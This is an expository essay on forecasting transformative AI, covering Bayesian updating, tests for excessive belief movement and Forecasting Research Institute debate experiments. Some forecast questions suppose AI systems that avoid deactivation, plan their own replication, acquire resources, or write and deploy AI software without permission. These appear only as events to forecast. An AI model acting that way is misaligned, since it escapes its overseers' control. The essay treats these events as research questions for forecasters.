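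In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he finds that he also underestimated progress. Because his conclusion supports his earlier argument, it would be useful for someone with long timelines to repeat the exercise.

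In August, the AI Futures Project reported that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive after 27 to 34 months. This still compares well with many sceptical forecasts. If the true figure is 80%, the scenario was proportionally closer to the actual pace than any forecast below 64% of the scenario's pace. However, the 70% to 90% estimate is the project's assessment of its own forecast.

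### From benchmarks to transformative AI

Someone who forecasts benchmarks accurately may still be wrong about transformative AI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, but he doesn't need to expect slow progress on benchmarks, because he puts less weight on them than Lifland does as evidence of how close AGI is. They could make identical benchmark forecasts every year and never learn from the results which of them is right about AGI.

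The tournament supports this concern. The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. Those views were about catastrophic risks rather than arrival dates, but the result gives no sign that the best short-term forecasters share a view of the distant future.

A rough calculation shows how much evidence survives. Suppose one camp gave a benchmark result a 30% chance, the other gave it 10%, and it happened. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that whichever camp understands benchmarks better is also right about transformative AI. Otherwise the two are unrelated, and the result had a 20% chance whoever is right about transformative AI. The two probabilities are then

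if the first camp is right about transformative AI: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.23

if the second camp is right: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.17

The ratio of 3 shrinks to about 1.35.

Even complete trust in the more accurate group may not change a forecast by much. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Trusting the two groups equally gives 5%. A likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the experts raises this to 7%, and a ratio of 65 raises it to 8.9%. Choosing between the groups cannot raise it above the experts' 9%.

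AI revenue also grew faster than almost everyone expected. Revenue is closer to economic impact than benchmarks are, so this is a reason to apply the record of benchmark forecasts to forecasts of economic impact. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue growth is evidence against the second half of that remark. Resolved questions about AI replacing whole jobs or running research projects would be even better evidence, but few forecasters have recorded probabilities for these.

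### How far a forecaster can expect to move

Bayes' rule also requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. This is called conservation of expected evidence. It implies that if you are sure next year's news will persuade you of a claim, you should already believe it.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith derives a limit from this rule. You should never think it more than 50% likely that your probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. In general,

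chance of later being at x or higher ≤ probability today / x

A forecaster whose probability is now 10% can therefore give at most a 25% chance that it will later be 40% or higher. If that chance were 50%, those cases alone would contribute at least 0.5 × 40%, or 20%, to the average of the forecaster's possible later probabilities, which should equal the current 10%.

Someone who gives near-term transformative AI a 5% probability should see at most a one-in-eight chance of ever raising that to 40%. Suppose this person would go to 40% if AI could do a month of a programmer's work on its own, and thinks there is an even chance of that by 2028. Those views are inconsistent with 5%, and the person should already be at 20% or more.

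Carlsmith thinks people break this rule because things they expect in the abstract don't feel real until they see them. A friend once told him that intelligent agents on Earth would soon be living in simulations, and he agreed. Months later he read a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation too, even though the paper had told him almost nothing he didn't already expect.

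The rule still allows some predictable updates, but an update that a forecaster is nearly sure of must be small. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI by 2036 a 10% chance. They are certain that it would require AI to complete month-long software projects by 2030, and they give that milestone a 90% chance. They should then expect a 90% chance that their estimate for transformative AI will rise, but only to 11.1%, and a 10% chance that it will fall to zero.

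Carlsmith also says people who find they were wrong should just say "oops" and change their minds. Someone who said 5% last year and now has good reasons for 40% should say 40%, even though such a large change suggests the 5% may have been a mistake.

The median dates in AI Impacts' surveys have moved earlier each time, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059, 2047 and now 2042. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the largest move. The median date from its 2,778 respondents was 13 years earlier than the one from researchers surveyed a year before. If researchers could have predicted this direction, they should have given earlier dates from the start. But three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way, and different people answered each time, so the pattern is only suggestive.

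### A test for excess movement

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived a related test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). It checks whether forecasters change their minds too much or too little for what they learn. They square each change in a forecaster's probability and add the squares to get the total movement. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For someone who starts with a well-calibrated prior and follows Bayes' rule,

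expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

This follows from conservation of expected evidence, which makes the average of q equal to p when a forecast is revised from p to q. The average of (q − p)² is therefore the average of q², minus p². The fall in uncertainty, (p − p²) − (q − q²), has the same average because p and q cancel on average. The equality still holds when we add up several revisions.

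Suppose someone successively publishes probabilities of 20%, 35%, 20% and 30%. The changes are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, so the movement, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.055. Uncertainty should on average fall by the same amount, but here it rises by 0.05, from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This suggests that the person is reacting to noise.

But the equation holds only on average, and a perfect forecaster will often produce a series like this. For example, a forecaster at 20% might have a 40% chance of seeing news that raises their forecast to 35%, and a 60% chance of seeing news that lowers it to 10%.

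| News | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 20% to 35% | 40% | 0.0225 | −0.0675 |
| Bad, 20% to 10% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Average | | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The averages match exactly, but this faultless forecaster has a 40% chance of changing their estimate and becoming more uncertain. Anyone who starts well below 50% and then sees evidence that raises their estimate will do badly on this test for a while.

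Greenblatt's probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 went from 25% to 15%, then up to about 26%. His movement was 0.022 and his uncertainty rose by 0.005, so he also moved more than the equation predicts on average. However, someone who starts at 25% should expect a total movement of about 0.19 by the time the answer is known. Greenblatt moved about an eighth of that in nearly a third of the time, so there is little sign that he overreacted wildly.

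Wider opinion swung further. According to Wiblin, people had become very pessimistic by October 2025, when the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying newer agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin thinks that enthusiasm about AI has risen and fallen since 2021 somewhat independently of the technology, and the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising throughout this swing. Forecasters who relied on the index had little reason to change their forecasts in either direction, but those who had doubted that agents would soon be reliable enough to use got important new evidence in December.

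The test needs the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date, so we can't apply it to most of these swings, where people usually published a median date or just expressed a mood. Medians can also move without any news. If a forecaster always gives transformative AI the same chance in each coming year, their median moves a year later with every year that passes, even though they haven't overreacted to anything. The AI Futures Project's revisions are also hard to test because its methods and assumptions changed along with its dates.

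Collecting many forecasters' probabilities wouldn't solve the problem if they all read the same news. If 20 people lowered their probabilities after GPT-5 disappointed them and raised them when better agents came out, their forecasts would be closer to one series than to 20 independent ones. To show that forecasters overreact, we would need their probabilities on many unrelated questions.

While people were still submitting forecasts to the 2025 survey, OpenAI's o3 raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. Before this, the median forecast for the end of the year was about 30% below the eventual score. Afterwards it was about 10% above, so forecasters were right to react to o3 but overreacted slightly.

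## Experiments with forecasters who disagree

The forecasters in the 2025 survey changed their minds when a new benchmark score came out. Debate is a harder test of whether people will change their minds, because they hear arguments instead of news. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and paid them to work out why.

The forecasters debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not when transformative AI would arrive. But they also forecast when AI would become powerful and whether economic growth would become explosive, and those forecasts bear on timelines. The institute's methods for measuring how much a future event would change someone's mind also bear on timelines.

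### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the experiment in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and an article in the journal *Risk Analysis* followed in 2025. They defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world's population stayed below a million or its yearly output stayed below $1 trillion.

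The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. In the institute's 2022 tournament, all of them had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The institute expected each to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

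The sceptics read Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays, and most attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Both camps argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. On these calls, they tried to summarise each other's views and looked for events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

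| Median probability of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After | Implied likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |

At the start, the odds implied by the two medians differed by a factor of about 330, or 8.4 bits. Eight weeks later, they differed by a factor of about 210, or 7.7 bits, so the gap in bits had shrunk by about 8%.

Not all of that was due to debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

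### What the camps expected, and when

The camps agreed about some kinds of AI progress. They disagreed much more about how soon AI would change the world.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work | 90% | 88% |
| Before 2030, AI can reliably write 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 70% | 65% |
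| By 2030, AI writes better AI-writing software unasked, and deploys it without permission | 2% | 10% |
| By 2070, world output rises at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year | 2% | 43% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The growth question is the closest to transformative AI. Every concerned participant gave it a probability of at least 15%, and no sceptic gave it more than 11.2%. Updating from 2% to 43% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 37.

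The sceptics expected a long delay between powerful AI and its effects because they thought a "long tail" of important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned camp. Concerned participants replied that AI would speed up its own development and could act on the world through people and computer systems, without robots.

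Even the disagreement about harm was partly about timing. The institute asked about a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics estimated a 30% chance of such a disaster within the next thousand years, and the concerned camp estimated 40%. For the period before 2100, the sceptics' estimate was only 7.6%, while the concerned camp's was 35%.

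### The likelihood ratio in a conditional forecast

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 events that might change people's minds. The researchers turned the best ones into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour.

For each question, participants gave their probability that the event would happen and their probability of a catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated each participant's probability of a catastrophe if the event *didn't* happen, using the rule that the participant's current probability of a catastrophe must equal the average of these two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely the event is to happen or not.

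These numbers contain a likelihood ratio, which we can find in the same way as for a published revision:

likelihood ratio = odds of the claim given the event / odds of the claim now

One question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. A concerned participant with the alias Yael gave this a 31.5% chance. Yael put the chance of a catastrophe at 22.9% overall, 30.5% if the answer was yes and 19.4% if it was no.

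| | Probability of catastrophe | Odds | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 22.9% | 0.297 | |
| If yes | 30.5% | 0.439 | 1.48 |
| If no | 19.4% | 0.241 | 0.81 |

Yael never had to estimate how probable the finding would be in a world heading for catastrophe, but the forecasts imply a probability of 0.315 × 0.305 / 0.229, or 42%, compared with 28% in a world without a catastrophe.

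People forecasting when transformative AI will arrive could use the same method. Someone who gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and would raise that to 25% after some event in 2028, is treating the event as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Giving these two probabilities is often easier than estimating how likely the event is if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and how likely if it doesn't.

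### Value of information

An event can have a large likelihood ratio and still be a poor question to wait for, because it may be very unlikely to happen. The "value of information" of a question accounts for this. It measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Write U for the catastrophe and E for the event:

value of information = P(E) × D(P(U | E), P(U)) + P(not E) × D(P(U | not E), P(U))

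D(p, q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, D is the improvement in score that a forecaster expects from replacing an old probability q with a new one p. With base-10 logarithms, Yael's D is 0.0066 if the answer is yes and 0.0016 if it is no. The value of information is then 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032.

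That number is hard to interpret by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the value of an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The oracle would be worth 0.234 to Yael, so the METR question is worth about 1.4% as much.

The next table gives some of the highest-scoring questions. The likelihood ratios are rough because they treat each camp's medians as the beliefs of a single person, whose prior is 25% or 0.1% depending on the camp.

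| Event by 2030 | Camp | Probability of event | Catastrophe if it happens | Likelihood ratio | Share of oracle's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their probability of catastrophe has halved | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 0.2 | 2.4% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 2 | 2.0% |
| METR or a similar group reports the three dangerous abilities | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 1 | 1.4% |
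| The same METR question | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 10 | 1.2% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 7.5 | 0.5% |

None of these questions can resolve as "no" before 2030, and the last two depend on superforecasters' views at that time, so it is too early to score the two camps on the full set.

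The concerned camp's ratio for the METR question was 1, but its members disagreed about how the finding would affect their level of worry. Some would become more worried because it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would become less worried because it would show that evaluators could catch such abilities in time.

For each camp, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Participants probably saw such a change as a sign that something had happened to justify it, rather than as a view to copy.

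For the median person in either camp, six questions had no value for forecasting catastrophe. One was whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Another was whether AI would write several published review articles and several top-ten apps by itself. The answers to both would be better evidence about timelines than about risk. Ten participants thought explosive growth by 2070 would raise the probability of a catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. A question that doesn't help forecast catastrophe can therefore still be very useful for forecasting transformative AI.

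### Value of discrimination

The "value of discrimination" measures how far an answer would bring two people together. It is the gap between their forecasts now, minus the gap they should expect once they know the answer:

value of discrimination = G(now) − [P(E) × G(if E) + P(not E) × G(if not E)]

Here G is D(a, b) + D(b, a), where a and b are the two people's probabilities. They usually disagree about P(E) too, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds on E. A negative result means they should expect to end up further apart.

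A sceptic with the alias Blake put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.2%. Blake gave the METR finding a 15% chance and would revise the catastrophe forecast to 0.22% if it happened and 0.196% if it didn't. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance, and the two estimates combine to about 22%. Yael's and Blake's forecasts of catastrophe are now 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap would grow to 30.3 points if the finding happened and shrink to 19.2 if it didn't.

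The answer should close 5.35% of their disagreement by the institute's measure. In percentage points, the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7. The report gives 21.48, which is 5.35% less than 22.7, but that percentage applies to the logarithmic measure. Most of the convergence would come from Yael becoming less worried if METR found nothing.

Yael and Blake can expect to converge only because they disagree about how probable the finding is. If both gave it the same probability, each person's average future forecast would equal their present one, so the expected gap couldn't shrink. People who want to settle a dispute about timelines should therefore look for events that one side expects and the other doesn't. Reliable AI programming was a poor choice in 2023, since the sceptics gave it 70% and the concerned camp 65%. The METR question was much better, because a yes would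 favour the concerned camp's median forecast over the sceptics' by 25 to 1, and a no would favour the sceptics' by 1.3 to 1.

The researchers compared all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For 49 of them, one of two versions of the METR question would reduce disagreement more than any other question. At the other extreme, the question about alignment researchers changing their minds would widen the gap for the median pair by about 10%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it wouldn't change their forecasts, whatever the alignment researchers came to believe.

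### Questions from conditional trees

The institute's conditional-trees study looked for better questions by interviewing people one at a time. A conditional tree is a set of linked questions whose branches show how the probability of an outcome would change with each answer. The 24 interviews produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then made the conditional forecasts needed to calculate the value of information. The new questions were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

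This suggests that forecasting platforms could learn more by asking experts what would change their minds. But popular questions are a weak comparison, because their writers weren't trying to predict a catastrophe decades away. In the adversarial collaboration, even the best questions were worth only a few per cent as much as an oracle to the median participant, so a question worth nine times as much as a typical one may still be worth very little. Eight superforecasters are also a small panel, and other people would update on different things. The study also measured only how far forecasters said they would update.

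The collaboration gives a reason to doubt such statements. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of the political response to AI. Their answers also depended on how long they thought about a question. One scenario had AI causing two escalating disasters by 2030. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on it, and 17%, which is below their starting point, when they spent about an hour.

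### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a much shorter experiment. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The two men also wrote the paper. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

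The average probability of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change | Reported likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points | 512 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points | 18 |
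| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points | 13 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points | 4 |

The paper also reports a ratio of 3,734 for the whole audience. These ratios measure the evidence that the event tended to move people in one direction, not the evidence that AI is dangerous. In the top row, all nine people who changed their answers moved up. If each had been equally likely to move either way, the probability of this would have been 1 in 512. The rival hypothesis, that everyone who moved was certain to move up, gives it a probability of 1, so the ratio is 512.

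That rival was chosen after the results were known, so it fits them as well as any hypothesis can. If we instead treat every possible share of upward moves as equally likely beforehand, the ratio for the whole audience falls from 3,734 to about 590. This is still very strong evidence that the event moved people upwards, though some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

The audience's own updates were small. Their average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 1.3. In odds terms, the hour at Harvard moved the average person about as far as eight weeks of debate moved the median participant in the collaboration. The Harvard change looks larger because a ratio of 1.3 adds six percentage points near 50% but almost nothing near 0.1%.

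### Why the arguments moved people so little

Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason the collaboration changed so few minds. In a survey at the end, each camp could state the other's best arguments well. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics didn't mention the concerned camp's claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

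Different starting probabilities explain much more of the disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned camp started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The METR finding had an implied likelihood ratio of about 10 for the median sceptic. That is a strong response to evidence, but it would only raise their probability from 0.1% to 1%. Someone who looks only at the final percentages could easily mistake a low prior for an unwillingness to update.

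The camps also reasoned differently about long chains of events. A sceptic might think that a catastrophe requires four things to happen and give each a 30% chance, which makes catastrophe 0.8% likely. A concerned participant might think that survival requires four things to happen and give each a 70% chance, which makes survival 24% likely and catastrophe 76%. Each gets a low probability for the outcome that they think requires several things to happen. Disputes about arrival dates can have the same structure, when one person lists everything that transformative AI by 2030 would require and another lists everything that would have to go wrong to delay it.

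One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the concerned camp relies on long theoretical arguments because it predicts a break with history, for which there are no past examples. Another agreed that this was probably right, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the camp's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is an extremely strong sign that its argument is wrong too.

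The failure to persuade is weaker evidence than this reply suggests. The institute chose sceptics whose forecasts were still low after months of debate in the 2022 tournament, so they were likely to stay unconvinced whichever camp was right. If the chance of their staying unconvinced was 80% with the concerned camp right and 95% with it wrong, the likelihood ratio for the concerned camp's view is 0.84. The Harvard results also suggest that people who already know the arguments change their views less, as they should if they have already updated on them.

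Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already given, may also have played a part. The experiment can't distinguish anchoring from a considered judgment that the arguments were weak. A better test would use people who had never made a forecast on the subject and randomly assign some of them to give a number before the debate.

The decisive evidence about a catastrophe may come long after 2030. Many sceptics expected AI to become dangerous only in later centuries, so a decade without a catastrophe would give them little new evidence. This is less of a problem for forecasts of near-term transformative AI. If two people now give it a 5% and a 40% chance by 2030, they should know in about four years whether it has arrived, even if they never accept each other's arguments.
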